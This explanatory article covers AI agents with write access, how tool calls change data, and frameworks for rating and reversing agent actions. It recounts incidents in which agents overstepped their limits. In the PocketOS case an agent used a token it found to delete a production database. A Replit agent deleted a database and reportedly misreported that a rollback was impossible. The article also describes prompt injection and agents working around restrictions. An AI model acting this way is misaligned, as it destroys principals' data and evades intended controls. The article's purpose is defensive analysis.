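# AI agents that can change data: unintended actions, existing access controls and recovery

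## How agents act through tools, and why writing differs from reading

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose and carry out actions through tools. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that looks up a customer, changes an address or sends an email. Many agents now have write access, which means permission to create, modify or delete data as well as read it. Write access accounts for much of an agent's usefulness in office work, but it also means that mistakes can be more serious. An agent with write access can remove records from a customer database, and they stay missing after the conversation ends, whereas a chatbot's mistake only leaves a wrong answer on a screen.

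Giving models tools is a recent practice. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand. This is slow, but nothing happens until a person acts on the model's suggestion. A model with tools can carry out the steps itself, without a person's involvement unless someone sets up the system to require it.

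### One call, from the model's text to a changed row

The running example is an invented retailer whose support agent has five tools: search customers, update customer, delete customer, issue refund and send email. Customer C-4417 writes in with a new email address, so the agent has to change one row in the customer table.

A language model cannot change data directly, because it only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the harness, does that. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop.

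The harness first sends the model the customer's message and a description of each tool, consisting of its name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. If a tool fits the customer's request, the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that other software executes. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three parts of a tool call: an identifier used to match the result to the call, the tool's name, and the inputs. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same exchange, and there too the developer's code takes the action.

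Next the harness has to get the request to the program that holds the customer data. The retailer's engineers could write code for that one connection. Or both sides can follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, by which services describe their tools to agents and receive their calls. In its July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The service runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the tools, and the harness contains a client that talks to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the standard, specifies one message for asking a server what tools it has and another for calling one of them. Leaving out some metadata, the call for customer C-4417 looks like this:

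```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 57,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_customer",
    "arguments": {
      "customer_id": "C-4417",
      "email": "new.address@example.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The server should check that the inputs fit the schema and that the caller has permission. It then sends the database a command, roughly `UPDATE customers SET email = 'new.address@example.com' WHERE id = 'C-4417'`, which changes the row. The server returns a short result ("1 record updated"), and the harness adds it to the conversation and calls the model again with the full conversation. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call or something else stops it, such as a length limit.

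The checks along this route mostly concern the form of a request. A schema catches a missing customer number, but if the model writes C-4471 instead of C-4417 and both customers exist, the request is valid and the wrong row changes. The model may also retry after an error, since the Model Context Protocol advises clients to return execution errors to the model so that it can adjust its inputs and try again. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it prescribes no particular way for users to interact with it. Anthropic offers developers a "tool runner" that executes tools automatically when the model calls them.

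The agent's closing message is also only a claim about what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an article on testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Likewise, the retailer needs to check the database row to know what the agent did.

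### What a wrong write does that a wrong read does not

Database engineers distinguish four operations: create, read, update and delete. Of the retailer's tools, only the customer search reads data. The update and delete tools change the customer table. The other two create a payment and a message in someone's inbox, and they are easy to overlook as writes because they leave the customer table unchanged. All four writing tools have side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the agent.

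Security specialists classify damage to data by which of three properties it harms: confidentiality (only the right people see the data), integrity (the data is correct and complete) or availability (the data is there when someone needs it). An agent can threaten any of these without an attacker being involved. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among its concerns that uncompromised models may endanger all three. NIST limited the request to agents that can affect external state, which it defined as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

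A wrong read mainly threatens confidentiality. If the agent looks up the wrong customer, someone may see details they shouldn't, but if nobody does, a second search fixes the mistake. A wrong write threatens integrity or availability, and repeating the operation correctly may not help. If the agent overwrites the email address of C-4471, the correct value is no longer in the row, so whoever repairs it has to find the old address somewhere else. A deletion removes the whole row, and perhaps the link between that customer and her past orders. A record created by mistake is usually easier to deal with, at least within one database, because no existing data was lost.

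Writes also outlast the session, and ending a conversation doesn't cancel them by default. The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions at the protocol level, so each request stands alone. A server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back the next time. Model Context Protocol gives a shopping cart and a database transaction as examples (a transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or are all cancelled). So if the retailer wants ten deletions to be treated as one transaction, its engineers have to build that.

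After an agent makes a wrong change, other people and programs keep working from the changed data. Anthropic notes that mistakes can propagate and compound as an agent modifies its surroundings over many turns, and they can also spread through everything else that uses the database. A billing program sends the next invoice to the wrong address. An employee sees that an order has no customer attached and cancels it. Both steps are reasonable given what the database contains, but any later repair must account for them. The damage from a wrong write therefore tends to grow until someone notices it, which is probably the most important practical difference between mistakes in writing and mistakes in reading.

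### Why read-only access can still do harm

An agent that can only read data is safer for the data's integrity, but it can still leak what it reads. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the conversation, which the harness sends back to the model at every turn, so the model can include that information in the inputs of any later call. For example, an agent could look up a customer's order history and, two steps later, include it in an email to somebody else.

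A tool call can disclose information even when it looks like a read. For example, a web search for a customer's name and illness sends both to the search company. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before they go to the server, to guard against "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data being sent where it should not go). A less obvious route is through the headers of a web request. MCP lets a server's developers mark certain inputs to be copied into these headers, where network equipment along the way can read them, and the standard warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data.

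Disclosure also can't be undone, whereas many writes can be reversed by restoring a backup. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, which only reads data, averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. These are a model's estimates and the gap is not large, but it seems right that the read scored higher.

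The same tool can sometimes both read and change data. One example in Model Context Protocol is a tool called `execute_sql`, whose main input is a query in SQL, the usual language of databases. Its text field accepts either a search or a command to delete a table, and nothing in the tool's name or schema limits it to searches. In the Model Context Protocol release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomes a way for tools to ask the user before running a query that would delete data.

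Checking the first word of a query is not enough to establish that it only reads data. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a statement that begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading, can call a function that deletes rows, and a statement that ends with a `SELECT` can delete rows partway through. Opening a web link can also change data. For example, a program that opens an "unsubscribe" link may change a subscription. Whether a tool's access is read-only depends on the permissions of the account it uses, not on the tool's description.

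### NIST's grid of tool access

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, came out of a workshop with about 140 experts that the institute held with its AI centre, then called CAISI (it now has the name CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). One of its two classifications combines what a tool permits with where the agent uses it:

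| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval-augmented generation | Use of one application through its screens or programming interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model. A deep research agent searches the open web in a similar way and writes up what it finds. Computer use lets the model control a mouse and keyboard, so it can potentially do anything a person at that machine could do. "Constrained" means that the tool limits which changes are possible, as a form limits which fields someone can fill in.

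The columns show how much a mistake could alter. The rows matter because of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The right row isn't always obvious. For the retailer's agent, the lower row seems the safer assumption because the agent reads customer support messages, which anyone can send, even though its in-house database and five fixed tools suggest constrained write in a trusted environment.

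The "constrained write" category is too broad, since it covers both correcting a telephone number and deleting a customer. NIST invites readers to add finer gradations, and two questions in its workshop report would supply them. The first is whether an action is stateful, with effects that linger and compound, or stateless. The second is whether it is reversible. The customer search is stateless. An address update is stateful but reversible if someone kept the old value. An email to a customer is stateful and irreversible. In its 2026 request for information, NIST asked how far organisations had got in practice with undoing or rolling back an agent's unwanted actions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

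The other NIST classification sorts tools by purpose, into perception, reasoning and action. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, applied it to 177,436 publicly available MCP tools. Action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads, but could match them to only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and a developer may download a server just to try it out. The figures support the claim that interest has moved towards action tools, but they don't measure how many writes agents perform.

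Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so a run of several hundred deletions would look harmless by that method if each deletion was unremarkable.

### The running example: 600 deletions

At the invented retailer, a manager tells the support agent to remove duplicates from the customer table, which holds 10,000 records. The agent searches the table, compares names and addresses, and deletes 600 records. Of these, 570 were duplicates, but the other 30 belonged to distinct customers, such as a father and son with the same name at the same address. The agent also emails a notice about each deletion and issues 12 refunds where the same charge seems to appear on two accounts.

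| Action | Total | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records deleted | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Notices sent | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Refunds issued | 12 | 10 | 2 |

If each call handles one item, that makes 1,212 writes, of which 62 (about 5%) were wrong. The agent had permission for every write, but the 62 are still unintended actions, meaning actions the person in charge did not want, whether or not the agent was allowed to take them.

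Staff notice the deletions six hours later. By then they have edited 400 other customer records, and those edits are correct and worth keeping. They have also re-created 8 of the 30 deleted records by hand, after complaints, without knowing that 22 more were missing. The 8 new records have new customer numbers and contain whatever the customers could supply over the telephone, so they don't quite match the ones the agent deleted.

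## How agents come to make changes nobody wanted

The 30 wrong deletions at the retailer began with an ambiguous instruction. The manager never said what counted as a duplicate. Ambiguity is one of five common causes of unintended actions. The others are a wrong assumption about which system is live, a workaround when something blocks the task, the use of a credential found by chance, and prompt injection. At least three of these causes played a part when a coding agent deleted a company's database in April 2026, which is probably the best documented case so far.

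### What each cause looks like in a log

Most harnesses can keep a log that lists the tool calls in order, with their inputs and results. When an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, the log contains no errors. The retailer's log would show some searches and then 600 deletions, each returning "1 record deleted". The only trace of the misunderstanding is the condition the agent used to select the records, so an investigator should find that condition and compare it with what the manager asked for. "Same name and same address" is a reasonable test for duplicates, and the investigator will see the flaw only if they realize that a father and son can share both.

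Software companies usually run at least two copies of a system: production, which customers use, and staging, where engineers try out changes first. When an agent confuses them, the log contains a sensible command with the wrong target. This is hard to spot because the targets may differ only by a few characters in a database's address, or by an identifier that a human reader can't interpret. It helps to check whether the log includes any call the agent made to confirm where it was connected before it changed anything.

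Agents run into errors all the time, and getting past them is part of what makes agents useful. The trouble starts when the way past an error is a change that nobody asked for. Suppose the support agent tries to update customer C-4417, and the database refuses because another record already uses that email address:

```
14:02:11  update_customer  C-4417  email=new.address@example.com
          error: email already in use by C-4471
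14:02:15  delete_customer  C-4471
          ok: 1 record deleted
14:02:18  update_customer  C-4417  email=new.address@example.com
          ok: 1 record updated
```

The agent had permission for all three calls, and the last one returned a success message. The warning sign is an error followed by a different kind of operation, here a deletion, on a record that the request never mentioned. (An agent may also pick a more powerful tool than it needs when nothing is in its way.)

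A credential is a secret, such as a password or a token, that a program presents to show that it may use a service. Developers often leave tokens in files on their machines. An agent that can read files and run commands can find and use these tokens, so its real permissions include whatever the tokens allow. The retailer's agent couldn't do this, since none of its five tools opens files or sends arbitrary web requests. When an agent does use a token it found, its log shows a search through files unrelated to the task, followed by a request to a service that nobody had connected to the agent. The service's log is much less informative, because the token and the request are both valid and usually nothing distinguishes the agent from the token's owner.

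With prompt injection, the log shows an outsider's text entering the conversation, followed by a call that doesn't follow from the user's request. A customer writing to the retailer might complain about a late parcel and then, in a line addressed to the agent, ask it to change the email address on somebody else's account. In its response to NIST's request for information, Anthropic (2026) warned that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can also change what the tool returns after a company has approved it.

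An agent that saves notes between sessions can act on text weeks after reading it. An attacker can plant a false statement in a document, which the agent saves and then acts on in a later session, with nothing suspicious in that session's log. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the agent saves a mistaken inference and treats it as settled. As of March 2026, Anthropic based its list of attack routes on its own research and testing, not on observed incidents. No attacker is known to have been involved in the deletions described below.

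### Harm within the permissions

In the same letter, dated 9 March 2026, Anthropic described a class of failure that it thought NIST's frameworks had no term for. Those frameworks deal with outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one. Neither category covers an uncompromised agent that works normally and stays within its permissions but still does harm.

The first example is an instruction to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that are both from the last month and from that person, but the agent deletes every email that meets either condition. Suppose the mailbox holds 900 emails from the last month and 200 from that person, with 40 in both groups. The user wants to delete those 40, but the agent deletes 900 + 200 − 40 = 1,060, including 1,020 that the user wanted to keep. The agent's reading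 is arguably the more literal one. No permission check would stop the deletion, and nothing in the log would look odd except perhaps the total.

In another example, an agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation to one person. In a third, an agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The email agent misread its instruction, whereas the calendar and salary agents found ways around a restriction. People tend to think in terms of outcomes, but permissions apply to tools and data. Whoever set up the calendar agent presumably wanted to stop it from sending messages, but removed only one tool for sending them.

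Anthropic calls these neither bugs in the conventional sense nor user errors. That description is convenient for a company that sells models, since it means that no product was defective. Arguably, an agent that deletes 1,060 emails without asking which reading the user meant is defective because it didn't ask. Anthropic's answer is that whether an action counts as resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent can't see. This is a fair point about the calendar invitation but a weaker one about the emails, where the ambiguity was obvious. In both cases, access control can't detect that an action is unwanted, because it only checks whether the caller has permission.

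### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its database was on Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Both sides have published an account of the deletion. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, told the story on the social network X on Saturday 25 April. For Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, responded on 28 April. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion itself to 24 April. Put together, the accounts give this sequence:

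1. Crane's company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment.
2. It met a credential mismatch, which means roughly that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway.
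3. For this it needed a token. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane says the company had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. The token's scope, the set of operations and data that a credential allows, covered the whole account. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. It did not name an environment.
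5. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. By Crane's count it took nine seconds.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so those disappeared too. The newest backup that Crane could still reach was three months old.

Neither account explains how an agent working on staging got the identifier of the production volume. The agent's later answer suggests that the two environments may have shared a volume.

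The agent made at least three errors. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a database volume, used a token that nobody had given it for the task, and did not check what the volume contained. Crane adds that it broke its written rules. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Its wording doesn't cover deleting a database volume, though its purpose obviously does.

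The two accounts disagree, however, about some of the surrounding faults. Crane argues that rules in a prompt are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the systems an agent calls. He mentions a bug in a Cursor mode that was meant to restrict agents to reading until the user approved a plan. A Cursor employee acknowledged the bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands even though its user had typed an instruction not to run anything.

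Crane claims that every Railway token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. These limits don't seem to restrict what a token can do within its scope, so a token created to manage one project's domains could probably still have deleted that project's volumes. Crane therefore appears to be right that tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations.

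Deletion through the API was also riskier than deletion by hand. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, whereas the API deleted it at once. A Railway employee told another customer that the 48-hour window didn't apply to API deletions and that the documentation called them permanent, in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a loss on or around 13 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay had been extended to the API and cited a production database that an agent had deleted.

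Crane says the backups were in the same "blast radius" as the original data, meaning that one failure could damage both, given the permissions in force. Many programmers who discussed the case on Hacker News held him largely responsible because he had left a powerful token in a file and kept no recent copy with anyone else. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Some commenters pointed out that a tired engineer could have made the same mistake about the volume. That seems right, and it is a reason not to put too much weight on the model's part in the accident. The agent could have made the same three errors without doing much damage if the token had worked only in staging, on a volume that production did not use, or if the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours.

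### How much PocketOS lost

Reports differ on whether PocketOS's data was recovered, mostly because they were written at different times. In his post of 25 April, Crane wrote that PocketOS was running again from the three-month-old backup with "significant data gaps". Customers had arrived that morning to pick up rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. He had spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

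Crane then posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* shows the post with the date 27 April, while Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, puts it on Sunday the 26th. Abdelwahab wrote on 28 April that the customer was "back up with all their data". Cooper told ABC News the next day that his team had needed 30 minutes, counted from when he contacted Crane rather than from the deletion.

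Some sources still repeat the earlier version. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the months since the old backup as a permanent loss. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry of 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". All three match the situation on 25 April. The later version has better support because Crane confirmed the recovery himself, after two days of publicly attacking Railway and contacting lawyers.

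It remains unclear which copy Crane's database was recovered from. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab also wrote that the API call had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" to the customer. So the agent may have hidden some of the backups without destroying them. Crane could not tell the difference until somebody at Railway looked, and recovering the database did not make up for the time his customers lost on Saturday.

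### Four other reported losses

The Replit case is the oldest of these. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, whose customers build software in a web browser. The agent had write access to a live database and deleted it. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later called this "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored. Retellings often add an unconfirmed detail, that the agent wrongly told Lemkin a rollback was impossible. If it's true, it may be the most useful part of the story, because people who believe a false statement about recovery can stop looking for a backup that exists.

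In July 2026 a developer lost the contents of a personal website because an AI agent entered one wrong setting in a command. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a toolkit that keeps a database's structure in step with a program's code. Its `migrate diff` command compares two versions of that structure, and can do so using a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database.

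Prisma therefore emptied the database and started rebuilding it from an out-of-date set of instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables and erased user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old instructions didn't include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

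This is a clear case of a wrong assumption about the environment. It would be easy to miss in a log, since a command for comparing things sounds as if it only reads data. The case also shows how much the design of an ordinary tool matters. Madden (2026) announced a version without a shadow database or a reset command in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog. The post is dated 30 July, the same as Antipov's article.

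Much less is certain about the reported deletion of 48,000 files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, relays a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That rate, about 468 files a second, suggests a single command that covered whole folders rather than thousands of separate choices. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer, so it evidently had permission to delete files there. But the developer has since removed the Reddit post the story is based on, and neither the exact permissions nor the amount recovered has been established.

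The television case, the most disputed, concerns the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, published on 15 October 2026, cites sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season. The programme director said the edit couldn't be recovered because a backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the whole season again. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. It is unclear from the public reports whether this means that a person deleted the files or that a person gave an agent access it shouldn't have had, which would be compatible with the sources' account.

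### Limits of the evidence

In most of these cases the victim is the main witness, and often the only one. Victims know what they lost, but they have reasons to describe their own precautions favorably. Crane writes at length about the failings of Cursor and Railway but says little about his own. The companies have interests too. Abdelwahab also uses the article to recommend Railway's newer products for agents, and claims that a fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But the retailer's agent had a fixed list of five tools, and it deleted 30 customers with one of them. PocketOS is unusual in having accounts from two parties in dispute. The points on which they agree, such as the token and the single request, are the firmest evidence in any of the five cases.

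Agents' explanations of their own actions need particular care. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he published the answer as a confession. The model keeps no separate record of its reasons to look up afterwards, so it generates a plausible reply from the conversation so far. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* linked the grovelling tone to the obsequiousness of the chatbots built on the same models. The agent began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing, then explained the whole accident as guessing. With a different rule in its instructions, it might well have given a different explanation.

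Parts of such a reply can still be useful. An investigator can check the log to see whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, but can't confirm from the log that the agent "guessed" or "decided". The Supabase agent, by contrast, reported the loss within minutes and, by the developer's account, without being asked. Such a message is valuable as an alarm, although somebody still has to look at the database to learn what is missing.

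Nobody publishes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Five losses would be one in 10,000 if agents had write access to live data in 50,000 sessions over the same period, but one in 10 million if they had it in 50 million. The true number of losses is also higher than five. Crane lists several earlier ones involving Cursor, including a user's dissertation that disappeared while the agent was looking for duplicate articles. Anthropic's study of almost a million tool calls doesn't give a loss rate, because it did not follow up what the calls damaged.

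The known cases probably also don't represent the full range of unwanted changes. Nearly all are deletions that somebody noticed quickly because a whole database or season was gone. An agent that overwrites a few dozen addresses in a table of 10,000 doesn't make the news, and its owner may never find out.

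## Listing the tools and rating what each can change

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that nobody at the company thought of as the agent's. It could therefore do more than its owner realized, and a check of its official tools would not have revealed this. Anyone about to give an agent write access can start with four steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, and the account each tool uses. For tools that come through MCP, ask each server for its full list, since a server may offer more than anyone wanted from it.
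2. List every credential the agent can reach, including tokens in files it can open. Treat each one as a tool that can do anything the credential allows.
3. Remove whatever the job does not need.
4. Rate each remaining call. What does it change? How many records can it reach? Who sees the result? Can anyone undo it, and if so, who?

Removing unneeded tools comes before rating the rest, because a removed tool needs no rating, approval step or backup plan. At the retailer, the delete tool is the obvious candidate, since answering customers' messages rarely requires deleting a customer's record. The retailer could reasonably remove it and leave the occasional clean-up to staff. The example assumes that the retailer keeps the tool, as many companies probably would.

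The question about reach needs one answer for a single call and another for a whole session. One call to the delete tool removes one record, but the harness lets the agent call it repeatedly, so over a session the agent can delete all 10,000 customer records unless something stops it.

### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* provides established terms for step three. It is one entry in a list of ten security risks that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes for applications built on language models. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever the cause. The definition covers errors as well as prompt injection, so an owner doesn't have to guess which is more likely.

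OWASP traces the weakness to three causes:

- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job doesn't require. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for example, but picks a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. Tools left over from a trial belong here too.
- Excessive permissions means that the account behind a tool can do more than the tool needs. A tool meant for reading may connect to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete.
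- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without anyone confirming them.

In OWASP's worked example, an assistant summarizes a person's incoming email, but its mail tool can also send messages. An attacker's email instructs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could prevent this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, limiting the login to reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Each measure is enough on its own, which helps in a company where different people choose the tools, create the accounts and design the approval steps, because one person's safeguard can make up for another's oversight.

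PocketOS had all three problems. The interface offered volume deletion to an agent doing a routine task in staging, the token covered the whole account, and the deletion ran without confirmation. In the case of the retailer's 600 deletions, only the agent's autonomy was excessive, because cleaning up duplicates required both the delete tool and permission to use it on any customer.

Removing a tool sometimes means replacing it with a narrower one. If an agent has to write a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files instead of one that can run any command on the machine. It also recommends logging and rate limits on calls, which it says can reduce damage but not prevent it.

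OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which gives the same three causes. For the first time, the ranking was based partly on recorded incidents, 6,639 of them, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The incidents counted for only a quarter of the weight, and a vote of practitioners made up the rest. The rise therefore mostly reflects what security specialists worry about, although the incident data also supported it. Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting a service's capacity) rose further, by four places.

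### MCP's four hints

An MCP server can attach labels to its tools that look like ready-made answers to step four. In a March 2026 post about these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed four, each with a default that applies when a tool's author leaves it out:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data, as well as add to it | true |
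| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended range of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The defaults are pessimistic, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. If a tool author forgets the hints, the client makes unnecessary approval requests, which are better than an unnoticed deletion.

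Idempotence matters mainly for retries. If the connection fails after a refund and the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice, whereas setting the same email address twice does no extra harm. A client can't use the hint to judge how much harm the first call did. The documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, marks an example user-deletion tool as both destructive and idempotent, because deleting the same user again changes nothing.

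Developers disagree about what counts as an open world. Nuxt's example labels the deletion tool closed because it contacts no external system. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, marks all the company's tools as open because they reach the company's own servers. A client that relied on the hint would treat two fairly similar tools in opposite ways. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing whether the four hints are adequate and has six proposed changes to consider.

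A more basic problem is that nothing in the protocol checks a hint against what the tool does. The server's author writes the hint, and the tool's code runs on the server, where the client usually can't inspect it. A malicious author can label a deletion tool as read-only, and a client that approves read-only tools automatically will run it without asking anyone. An honest author may also choose the wrong label, or change the code and forget to update the label. Under the specification, clients should therefore distrust hints unless they trust the server. The retailer can use hints from its own engineers as a quick guide to what a tool does, but it should treat hints from a stranger's server as unverified.

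Even accurate hints omit much of the information required in step four. None of the four hints covers how many records a call can reach or who could undo it. Each hint also describes a whole tool, although one call to that tool may be far more dangerous than another.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated 17 November, propose a scale for the question about undoing. It has five classes, and each comes with a suggestion for how freely an agent may act:

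| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
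| R4 | Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act alone |

An action is rated R1 if restoration is possible, meaning the data can be returned to exactly the state it had before. R2 requires only that compensation is possible, through a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it. If the retailer charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, her balance is right again, but both entries stay on her statement and she was short of the money for a few days. R3 covers irreversible actions, which allow neither restoration nor compensation, and, as a matter of policy, any change to access rights, credentials or the availability of a service.

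Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever took the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the retailer keeps a log with a full copy of every deleted customer. This meets the first condition but not the second, because none of the agent's five tools creates a customer, so a staff member has to do the repair. An overwritten email address meets the first two conditions if the old address was saved, because the update tool can write it back. The third condition fails if an order confirmation has already gone to the wrong address. The paper's recovery experiments suggest that the repair must also not erase correct changes made since the mistake.

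The class rates what a call does when it succeeds as requested, in a particular system and for a particular actor. When a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. An unclassified tool starts at R4. Whoever runs the system can lower a class and record the reason, for example that the software saves a copy first. If the save fails, the original class applies again. The class of a disclosure can't be lowered this way, because a backup can't undo someone having read the data.

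The PocketOS deletion shows how much a rating depends on knowing how the data can be recovered. In hindsight the deletion was R3, because staff at Railway had to restore the data, but on 25 April Crane had good reason to think it was R4.

The scheme seems too lenient on changes that trigger notifications. A message meant for an outsider is always R4, but a change that merely triggers a notification is rated only on the change itself. If the retailer's database automatically emailed customers about every edit, an edit could still be R1, although the email could not be taken back. The retailer would do better to rate the notification as well.

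### What the registry and its review can show

To test the scheme, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each a draft class. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read are irreversible, and only 49 are restorable or compensable.

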